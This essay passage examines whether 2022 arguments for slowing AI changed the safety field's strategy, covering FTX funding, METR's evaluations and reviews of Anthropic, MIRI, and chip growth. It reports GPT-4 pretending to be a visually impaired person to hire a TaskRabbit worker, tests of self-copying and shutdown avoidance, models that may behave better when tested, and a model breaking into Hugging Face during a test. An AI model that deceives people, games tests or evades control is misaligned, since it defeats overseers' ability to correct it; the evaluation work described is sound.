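| Epoch | April 2022 | Forecasting | $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy | Work out when and how transformative AI will arrive | Probably not |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Governance | Nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy | Place people with technical knowledge in the US government | Probably not |
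| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Technical, with training and outreach | $6.5 million from the FTX group | Reduce large-scale risks from AI | Possibly |
| Evaluations Project at the Alignment Research Center | 2022 | Technical, for use in governance | The parent organisation's budget | Find out whether a model is dangerous | Possibly |

It takes months to plan, staff and fund an organisation, so one that opened in April 2022 is very unlikely to have been founded in response to papers published that month. Conjecture is the clearest example. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it on 8 April, within days of the PaLM and DALL-E 2 papers. They already had investors, a London office and staff hired mostly from EleutherAI, the collective that lc had tried to persuade to stop its work.

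Short timelines were still part of why Conjecture was founded. In its announcement, Conjecture (2022) writes that it assumes short timelines by default and thinks the first AGI will probably come from modern machine-learning methods. Its founders believed this before the belief spread. They made Conjecture a for-profit company because they thought this was the quickest way to attract investment and still be free to expand alignment research, and they kept complete control. They also planned to train large models without advancing the state of the art and to keep their research private by default, in case publishing it did harm. Both policies would count as ways to avoid speeding up AI, although Conjecture presented itself purely as an alignment company.

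Epoch, now called Epoch AI, dates its founding to April 2022, but its research had started earlier. *Announcing Epoch*, published that June, says the team had already published a study of the computing power used to train more than 100 models over the history of machine learning. Its seven founders wanted to know when and how transformative AI would arrive because funders, policymakers and technical researchers needed the answer to choose a strategy. Their interest in the date does not show that they expected it to be soon. The announcement also names Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team as a close collaborator, so that team was at work by then. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, which means it lent the new group its legal status and administration.

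The Horizon Institute pays for people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its fellowship closely resembled one that Open Philanthropy had announced in 2021, and its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had come from CSET. The institute fits the older plan of giving governments experts to turn to, and that plan could have led someone to found it without having heard of the fire-alarm post.

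The evidence about the other two is less clear. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety with Oliver Zhang, had set out much of its research agenda in a paper with colleagues in September 2021. But the organisation took shape during 2022, when worry about AI and money for AI safety were both growing, and nothing in its early history distinguishes their effects. Beth Barnes started the Evaluations Project at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano had founded in 2021. Testing models for dangerous abilities makes most sense if they might soon have some, so short timelines explain this project better than they explain the others. But the idea of outside checks was already at least two years old.

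Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, another alignment group, all began in 2021, the year before the alarm, so the alarm probably did not cause the new organisations. It is more likely that some people already had short timelines in 2021 and acted on them, and that many others reached the same view in 2022, when there were more organisations to join.

### The FTX Future Fund

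New funding explains some of the growth. In July 2021 Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. Much of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On 28 February 2022, a month before the first of that spring's AI models appeared, his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to spend at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, on improving the long-term future. Its main funding areas included AI and pandemic prevention.

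By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, or roughly $33 million a month. It also ran a competition for project ideas. With so much money available, even lc's proposal for an organisation to persuade AGI researchers to stop, which lc called close to taboo, had a plausible funder within days. One of the first replies suggested entering it in the competition. The deadline had passed, but another commenter was confident that the fund would still consider the idea if somebody it respected pointed it out.

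The fund's staff did not expect AGI especially soon. In September 2022 they offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change their minds about AI, and published their existing estimates. They gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, while Cotra had just moved her median for transformative AI to 2040. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15%, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. The April alarm therefore did not produce the field's largest new source of money, and the fund's staff were calmer than many of its applicants.

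FTX stopped customer withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's whole team resigned the day before the filing, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. People who had left jobs or hired staff because of those promises had to find money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, the obvious place to ask, paused most of its new commitments in this area while it worked out how much the remaining donors could support.

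Recipients also had reason to worry about money they had already spent, because Bankman-Fried had taken customers' deposits and a bankruptcy court can order recipients to repay their grants. The Alignment Research Center, which then housed the Evaluations Project, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's central organisations, later agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $27 million. The estate also investigated the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received between May and September. By then the organisation had another backer, Open Philanthropy, which had granted it about $5.2 million in the month of the collapse.

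Conjecture had named Bankman-Fried among its investors. In April it had argued that appealing to many investors would make it easier to choose loyal ones and to give researchers security for years. Seven months later, Bankman-Fried had lost his fortune. Conjecture stayed open, which suggests that it was right to seek several funders, even if he was a poor choice.

None of the six organisations and projects in the table closed that winter. FTX's collapse probably did more harm to independent researchers and to projects that had not yet started, which had no institution behind them, and nobody can know which organisations would have been founded with another billion dollars. It is also hard to separate the effects of losing the field's fastest-spending donor from those of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing and which drew public attention to the field.

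FTX's biggest payment to an AI organisation was an investment in Anthropic, a company building frontier AI. In the spring of 2022, FTX supplied about $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised. Two years later, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares for more than $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. By then, the Future Fund's grants to people worried about AI had become a liability for some recipients.

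### How a test could delay a release

Among the projects in the table, the Evaluations Project had the most direct way to delay dangerous AI. As Larsen and colleagues described it, a company would run the tests on an advanced model it had trained and postpone the release if they revealed frightening behaviour. Ideally, the result would convince several laboratories to slow down, perhaps delaying dangerous AI by years. They added that the main benefit might be preventing a catastrophe outright, since stopping the release of one sufficiently dangerous model could do that.

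Each of these steps can fail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the company agrees to run the tests, a 60% chance that the tests detect a real danger, and a 60% chance that the company then holds the model back. The release is delayed in about 29% of such cases. If there is a 40% chance that rivals follow, the whole field slows in only about 12% of cases. These numbers are invented, but they show why the project needed both good tests and companies willing to accept them.

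Larsen and colleagues answered the worry about rivals by arguing that, if outside audits became normal, talented researchers might refuse to work for a company that avoided them, and a later law could make audits compulsory. A new developer would then face the same tests as the old ones. The Evaluations Project followed this route from a voluntary technical project to governance quite quickly.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and gave Barnes's team early access before releasing it the following March. The team tested whether the model could gather resources, copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. In one exercise, a researcher helped it hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight. But it was bad at most of what it would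 need to do to keep running on its own. The team had no way to train the model further for these tasks and did not test the final version, so it could not say how much a determined user might get GPT-4 to do.

The test therefore gave OpenAI no reason to hold GPT-4 back. A good result like this one doesn't show whether the method works, because that depends mainly on what a company does after a bad one. In September 2023 Barnes's team promoted responsible scaling policies, in which companies decide this in advance. A company names the abilities that would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards, and commits to stop training or releasing models that reach them until the safeguards improve. Anthropic published the first such policy that month. It was a conditional halt in Grace's sense, but it bound only the company that adopted it, and that company could rewrite it.

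The project became a separate non-profit later that year and took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). On its website in 2024, METR argued that agreed standards would make it harder for a company to press on with a dangerous model without much thought. It said standards might also reassure outsiders and give companies more reason to pay for alignment research. It had not decided whether to set standards itself.

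METR has since grown much larger. It runs on donations, and its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a scheme run by the conference organisation TED. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the AI agents they use internally and the risk that such agents might start operating outside the company's control. The aim in 2022 was to test models before their release, and by 2026 evaluators were also worried about models that no customer had seen.

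The link between a bad evaluation result and a delayed release weakened in the meantime. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One is that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage, including delaying its model Mythos. Anthropic may still postpone a release, but under the newer policy an outside evaluator who finds a serious problem can't point to a promise that it will.

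### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and 186 pages long, covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues through numbered claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide from testers, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour unnoticed. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so Anthropic also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. It lists ways it might be wrong. For example, its models might recognise tests more often than it believes and behave better in them as a result.

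In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so the finding is reassuring only in the short term.

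The reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious limitation for a test meant to trigger a delay, because a finding of low risk is reassuring only if the test would have detected a higher one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but had to take Anthropic's account of that evidence largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR changed only minor wording and points of method, not its conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's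 monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR had already shown that a critical review could have some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. The criticism improved the argument for going ahead, which is a much smaller effect than delaying a model.

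METR had much better access for the same section of the August report, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, nearly four months after the date its findings described. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is the closest METR has come to the result envisaged in the 2022 plan, in which an outside evaluator announces that a model may have reached a level the company set in advance.

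Readers could check little of the reasoning behind METR's assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. People who favour slowing AI can hardly object to that reason, since Grace herself recommended that laboratories publish less. But the secrecy also forces the public to rely on METR's judgement. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

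Some critics think METR can't do this job. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies permanently host outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. Gyges quoted METR's own admission that it shares a building with some people at AI companies and that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies, which would probably require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

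A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic addressed part of this objection by announcing that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress bad news. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

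Better access and more independence would not settle what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify companies' claims before anyone has worked out which claims are worth verifying. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a company that reports good scores on an alignment test may have trained its model to do well on that test. She thinks opaque judgement can't be the basis for safety standards. METR's reviews support her view. In two of them, METR judged the risk to be low but had serious doubts about how anybody could know.

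Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved, including in the real world. In one incident, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test of its abilities. That dangerous-capability evaluation may well have helped to delay AI, though only because it went wrong.

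## Did strategy change, or only what people said?

In April 2022 some readers took Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post to mean that MIRI had adopted a new plan. A colleague at MIRI corrected them in a comment endorsed by Yudkowsky and by Nate Soares, who then ran the institute. The colleague explained that the title was a joke, partly because "believing p(doom) is high isn't a strategy". The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and that its researchers were free to motivate themselves however they liked.

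MIRI's history supports the colleague's point. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares saw only a 5% chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in 2015, then gloomy again. In a 2021 survey, five MIRI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 66% to 98%. Over those years MIRI worked on the mathematics of idealised agents, then on a programme with much more engineering, and, from 2023, on persuading governments. Its leaders expected disaster for most of that time, so their pessimism alone can't explain why they changed course when they did.

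Strategy changes when people or money move, when an organisation changes its plans, or when somebody makes a sacrifice they would earlier have refused, such as resigning. A rise in p(doom) doesn't count, and neither does an essay that gives new reasons for doing the same work. If only the reasons and the tone change, that is a change of rhetoric, as when an engineer signs a petition for slower AI and goes back to training larger models. The line is less clear for campaigners, whose work is talking, and for anyone who risks their job by speaking.

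People could also change strategy without turning to slowing AI. One LessWrong reviewer, who had talked to newcomers, would not have been surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one post, apparently "Death With Dignity". If so, the alarm moved people into the kind of work the community already favoured.

### Where people and money went

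By one estimate, about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 100 on non-technical work, which covers governance, policy and advocacy. An updated count in September 2025 put the figures at about 600 and 500, so the non-technical share had risen from 25% to 45%.

Funding is harder to track. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. For later years, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a database of 323 events in the field's history, separates grants for governance from grants for technical work. The table combines the database's figures with the staff estimates. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure, and the technical grants for 2021 and 2024 include only Open Philanthropy's.

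| Year | Technical staff | Non-technical staff | Governance grants | Technical grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | $3.6 million | $81.7 million |
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | $10.3 million | – |
| 2023 | – | – | $18.4 million | $24.6 million |
| 2024 | – | – | – | $28 million |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | – | – |

The estimate of fivefold growth in non-technical staff is probably too high. About 250 of the people in the 2025 count worked for organisations founded before 2022. Unless those organisations had together grown to two and a half times their 2022 size, the estimate for 2022 missed many of their staff. The 2025 count also includes people who work on other subjects. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff dealt with the most advanced AI. The technical count leaves out some people, especially academics who don't work for a safety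 organisation.

Some of the growth is certain, however, because about 195 of the non-technical staff worked for organisations that began, or first took up this work, in 2023 or later. Of these, 85 worked for the British, European and American government bodies that deal with advanced AI.

Figures in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* suggest that governance funding began growing quickly before ChatGPT, although the paper describes it as exploding afterwards. Governance grants grew by a factor of 2.4 in 2021, 2.9 in 2022 and 1.8 in 2023. ChatGPT came out with one month of 2022 left, so funders had probably agreed most of that year's grants by then.

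Governance funding grew much less sharply if the largest early grant is spread over the years it paid for. Open Philanthropy's $55 million for CSET covered five years from 2019, or $11 million a year, but the database records only $1.5 million of governance grants for all of 2020. With $11 million added to each year, funding doubled from about $15 million in 2021 to $29 million in 2023, instead of growing fivefold.

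Open Philanthropy's technical grants were much lower in 2024 than in 2021. One or two large grants can produce a peak like that of 2021, so this isn't good evidence that the funder moved money from research to governance. But Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, now thinks it did too little. It has admitted more than once, including in its annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable. Cotra, one of its researchers, had moved her forecast ten years closer in August 2022, so beliefs at the field's largest funder changed long before its spending did.

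Not every reorganisation in these years was a response to AI. Berger also announced a major change of direction for the funder, but linked it to the finances of its main donor, Good Ventures, which was approaching the level of spending its founders had planned.

Governments became large funders in 2023. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $159 million from Britain for its AI institute and related research, $36.5 million from Canada and $19.7 million from Australia. It records no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024, and about $97 million over the following two years. This was a real shift in funding, but few of these governments wanted to delay AI. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, and it shifted its work further towards cyberattacks.

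Very little of the growth went to people who openly campaign for a slowdown. In the 2025 count, PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and the AI Futures Project had about 50 people between them, less than 5% of the field. In late 2024, PauseAI US told donors that it had only enough money to last until the end of the year. It had received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's biggest donors. The international group PauseAI published a list of what it would do with more money. With €200,000, it could hire somebody to run its social media. PauseAI has also argued that building a mass movement is a badly neglected way to reduce the risk. It has an interest in saying so because it is asking for donations, but the staff numbers are consistent with the claim.

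The share is larger if it includes people who test models for dangerous capabilities, which Larsen and colleagues counted as buying time. METR, Apollo Research and the British institute had about 100 technical staff in 2025, a sixth of the technical total, and none of the three was an independent organisation in 2022. This is the largest movement of people into work that could delay AI, but it is well short of the 40 to 60% of alignment researchers that Larsen and colleagues wanted.

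### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI changed its plans more than any other organisation in the 2022 debate, and it explained why. It had changed them before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

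In 2017 MIRI began its more engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020 Soares reported that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main effort. For the next two years MIRI supported research on a smaller scale, looked for better plans and set out its disagreements with other researchers at length. "Death With Dignity" and *AGI Ruin* come from this period, when MIRI had lost its old strategy and had not yet found another.

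MIRI found a new strategy in 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described it in January 2024. MIRI would work on policy, communications and research, with research probably a lower priority than the other two. The policy work aimed for an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments wouldn't agree to that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later.

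Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI's hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time had fallen further, and its hope of persuading people had risen. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also responded to talk of extinction more sensibly than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their p(doom).

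MIRI did change its strategy, since it moved effort away from the work it had the most experience in. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. One colleague dissented in the announcement itself, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that the case for regulation needed better technical evidence more than publicity. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

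Judging by the dates, the alarm of spring 2022 explains little of MIRI's change in strategy. The institute had lost faith in its research more than a year earlier, and it gained faith in the public only afterward. In 2022, MIRI mostly changed how openly it stated its pessimism.

### What participants remembered

The most direct testimony about strategy comes from LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, which opened in December 2023. One reviewer of Grace's essay wrote that there had been a "pretty large shift" in strategy around the time she published it, both in the reviewer's own work and in many other people's, and that slowing AI had become a much more common goal.

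The reviewer could not tell how much of this the essay had caused, but their best guess was that it had been very influential. The review did not list what anyone had stopped or started doing. It is good evidence that people's goals changed, but weaker evidence that their work did.

The same reviewer disliked much of the advocacy that followed, which felt "much more rhetorical". The arguments that won support were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. In the reviewer's opinion, anyone who accepted these as reasons to stop AI would have to oppose a large share of technological progress, which has been the main cause of humanity's success. The reviewer thought it might still be wise to ally with people who have these worries, but hard to do so without starting to confuse their beliefs with your own.

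The complaint is that the rhetoric changed, meaning the reasons people gave, but the strategy changed with it. A campaign that wants a law needs votes from people who don't fear extinction, and some later supporters do argue from milder dangers. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, supports that year's petition by AI company employees. Its main worry is that very fast progress will strain an already fragile society while competition and debt push the companies to keep going. Someone who thinks this can reasonably want a slower pace without expecting AI to kill anyone.

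Not everyone whose work changed came to support a pause. One person who answered the question *How did you update on AI safety in 2023* was about to join the British government's AI institute. The year's events had made them less sure that a pause within the next year or two would be good, because a later pause seemed more valuable. But they thought governments needed to build expertise in policy and testing before the danger was close.

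80,000 Hours shifted its work towards AI before it announced the change. In 2025 the careers organisation said it would concentrate on advanced AI, which dismayed some people in effective altruism who cared about other causes. A participant in the discussion *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* pointed out that the organisation had already been working mainly on AI for about a year.

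Another reviewer of Grace's essay recalled raising an earlier form of the idea in July 2021, when they told Yudkowsky they wished they could make some dangerous line of research, either AI capabilities or the engineering of more dangerous viruses, deeply embarrassing to work on. The reviewer recalled Yudkowsky answering that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reviewer had since decided that Yudkowsky was wrong, because people in a slightly different culture might well find human genetic engineering exciting instead of distasteful.

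### People who went on building AI

Safety-minded people did not leave the leading laboratories in large numbers. In the 2025 count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employed about 85 of the roughly 600 technical safety staff. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and went to Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's alignment team with Leike, left at the same time and founded a company whose sole aim is to build a safe superintelligence. Both still held the old idea that careful people should be among those who build the most powerful AI.

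Daniel Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton both made sacrifices that went well beyond signing a public statement. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

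The 1,337 employees who asked the American government to help pace AI progress are harder to classify. Signing may have hurt their prospects a little, but they could sign and keep building AI. They were also asking for a rule that would bind their competitors, so the request doesn't show what they would give up if their competitors gave up nothing. They could still be sincere, because someone who thinks one company can't usefully stop by itself has good reason to ask for a law and keep working until it passes.

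The companies' own behaviour is mixed. One LessWrong commenter credited Anthropic with holding back products in its early years that it could have rushed to market, but was unsure whether building the most advanced systems did more good than harm. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, while its chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic gave something up when they slowed training in 2026, but they did so after their own models misbehaved, and it would be difficult to trace the decision to an essay from 2022.

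A similar gap exists among people who don't work for laboratories. On LessWrong, a computer science student asked why so many people in AI safety favoured slowing AI but didn't publicly support PauseAI. The student suggested they should either support the group or work out what was wrong with it. Some of them may have agreed with PauseAI's cause but thought its campaign was bad.

### Before and after ChatGPT

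OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the worldwide attention it drew to AI could instead explain the changes that followed the texts of 2022.

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes "Death With Dignity", and lc proposes persuading AGI researchers to stop | Words |
| August 2022 | Scott Alexander sets out the case against slowing AI | Words |
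| Early November 2022 | Larsen and colleagues urge alignment researchers to buy time | Words, and the advice that the three gave |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 22 December 2022 | Grace publishes her essay | Words |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter | Words, from far more people |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Staff and money |
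| January 2024 | MIRI describes the strategy it adopted in 2023 | An organisation's plans |

The argument for delay predates ChatGPT. lc published before its release, as did Larsen and colleagues. Grace published three weeks after the release, but she wrote that she had been discussing the subject with people for many months. The reviewer who reported the shift in strategy had read a draft about a year and a half before writing the review, which would put that reading around the middle of 2022.

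Some changes in what people did also came first. Governance grants nearly tripled in 2022, Barnes's team had begun testing models, and the LessWrong commenter with the shorter timeline had switched to favouring a slowdown that April. Larsen and his co-writers had stopped advising nearly every technical person to work on the central problems of alignment. The changes were small, and grants had already begun growing in 2021.

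The larger changes in strategy came after ChatGPT, and most of them depended on it or on GPT-4. The pause letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4, so nobody could have written it in that form in 2022. Governments set up their institutes after a year in which AI had become a subject for heads of government. PauseAI and ControlAI both date from 2023. MIRI said it changed course partly because of the new models and the public's reaction to them.

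The pause letter was mostly a change in what people said. Tens of thousands signed it, but no large laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed although he had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, two weeks earlier. Still, the letter showed others that they could call for a pause without ridicule, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to fund a campaign or draft a bill.

A commenter on Grace's essay had argued that most policymakers and AI researchers found the risk too speculative to outweigh the benefits of fast progress, and that a campaign that assumed more support than it had would choose the wrong measures. The commenter recommended first producing evidence that would convince scientists. If most scientists came to think the risk was high, governments might spend tens of billions of dollars on safety. Another commenter replied that opinion was already moving quickly, so past behaviour was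 a poor guide. By the end of May 2023 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, had signed the statement on extinction.

That was much faster than the first commenter seems to have expected. It happened mainly because people had used the models and found them impressive, and had little to do with new evidence about alignment. Most likely, a small group worked out the case for delay during 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 then gave them listeners, donors and a reason to try politics. Without the earlier arguments, the public would probably still have been alarmed in 2023, but fewer people would have been ready to say what governments should do.

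ChatGPT also showed investors how popular AI could be, which helped fund the faster progress that campaigners wanted to prevent.

### From "buying time" to Plan A

In 2022 Larsen recommended projects that a few people could start on their own, such as a conference or a convincing demonstration. In July 2026 Larsen, Kokotajlo and four others published the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which would delay superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement between the United States and China. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

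Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, summarised in Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The first is to gain time by forbidding an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. The second is for companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but not their customers' conversations. The third is to spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. The fourth is to make progress under the deal reversible. If the deal broke down, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could use the extra computing power to race ahead.

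Two of these principles reverse the advice of 2022. Grace and Larsen both recommended that laboratories publish less, and Alexander wanted careful laboratories to stay ahead. Secrecy and a lead make sense for a laboratory acting alone. But if every developer has agreed to stop at the same level, letting others catch up does much less harm, and openness lets developers check that nobody is cheating. The fourth principle directly addresses the problem of overhang.

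According to the plan, inspection is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which governments could require owners to declare. Its cost estimate for the first inspection equipment is less than $10 billion.

Change would still feel fast during the slowdown. According to Rodriguez and Cox, AI would reach the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s and then pause there. The economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. This is presumably not what many people have in mind when they tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

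The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe, and he doesn't expect people to solve the problems in time. He told Axios it is still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

Plan A is a change of strategy for the AI Futures Project, which was known for its forecasts and now campaigns for what it thinks should happen. The plan is so far only a proposal to the governments that would have to carry it out.

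Congress has gone a little further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the list of traits is broad enough to criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said that a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban is close to the first principle of Plan A.

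In 2022, people in the safety community were still arguing about whether it was wise to say "slow down AI" in front of their friends at AI labs. Two members of Congress have since proposed a ban. This shows a change in what politicians are willing to propose, but the country will act differently only if Congress passes the ban, which neither the White House nor most of the industry wants.

### Whether AI slowed

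No deliberate effort has visibly slowed AI progress. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the chips sold in any nine months have about as much computing power as all the chips sold before them.

This is slower than in 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold, but growth would have slowed even without any campaigning. In 2023, companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT came out, and sales started from a much smaller base. No chip maker could have kept up sixfold growth for three more years, which would have multiplied sales by 216.

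Chips are also only one source of progress. In early 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon, the measure he considers most important. So by that measure, progress sped up while growth in chip sales was well below its peak.

These figures could hide a small delay. If everything done since 2022 had set the industry back by one month, quarterly chip sales would now be about 7% lower, but nobody knows to within 7% what they would otherwise have been. With 300 equally productive researchers, an extra month would add 25 years of one person's research, enough to justify a good deal of campaigning. The figures could just as easily hide a month's acceleration, since people who worried about AI also founded Anthropic, whose models have pushed every other laboratory to move faster.
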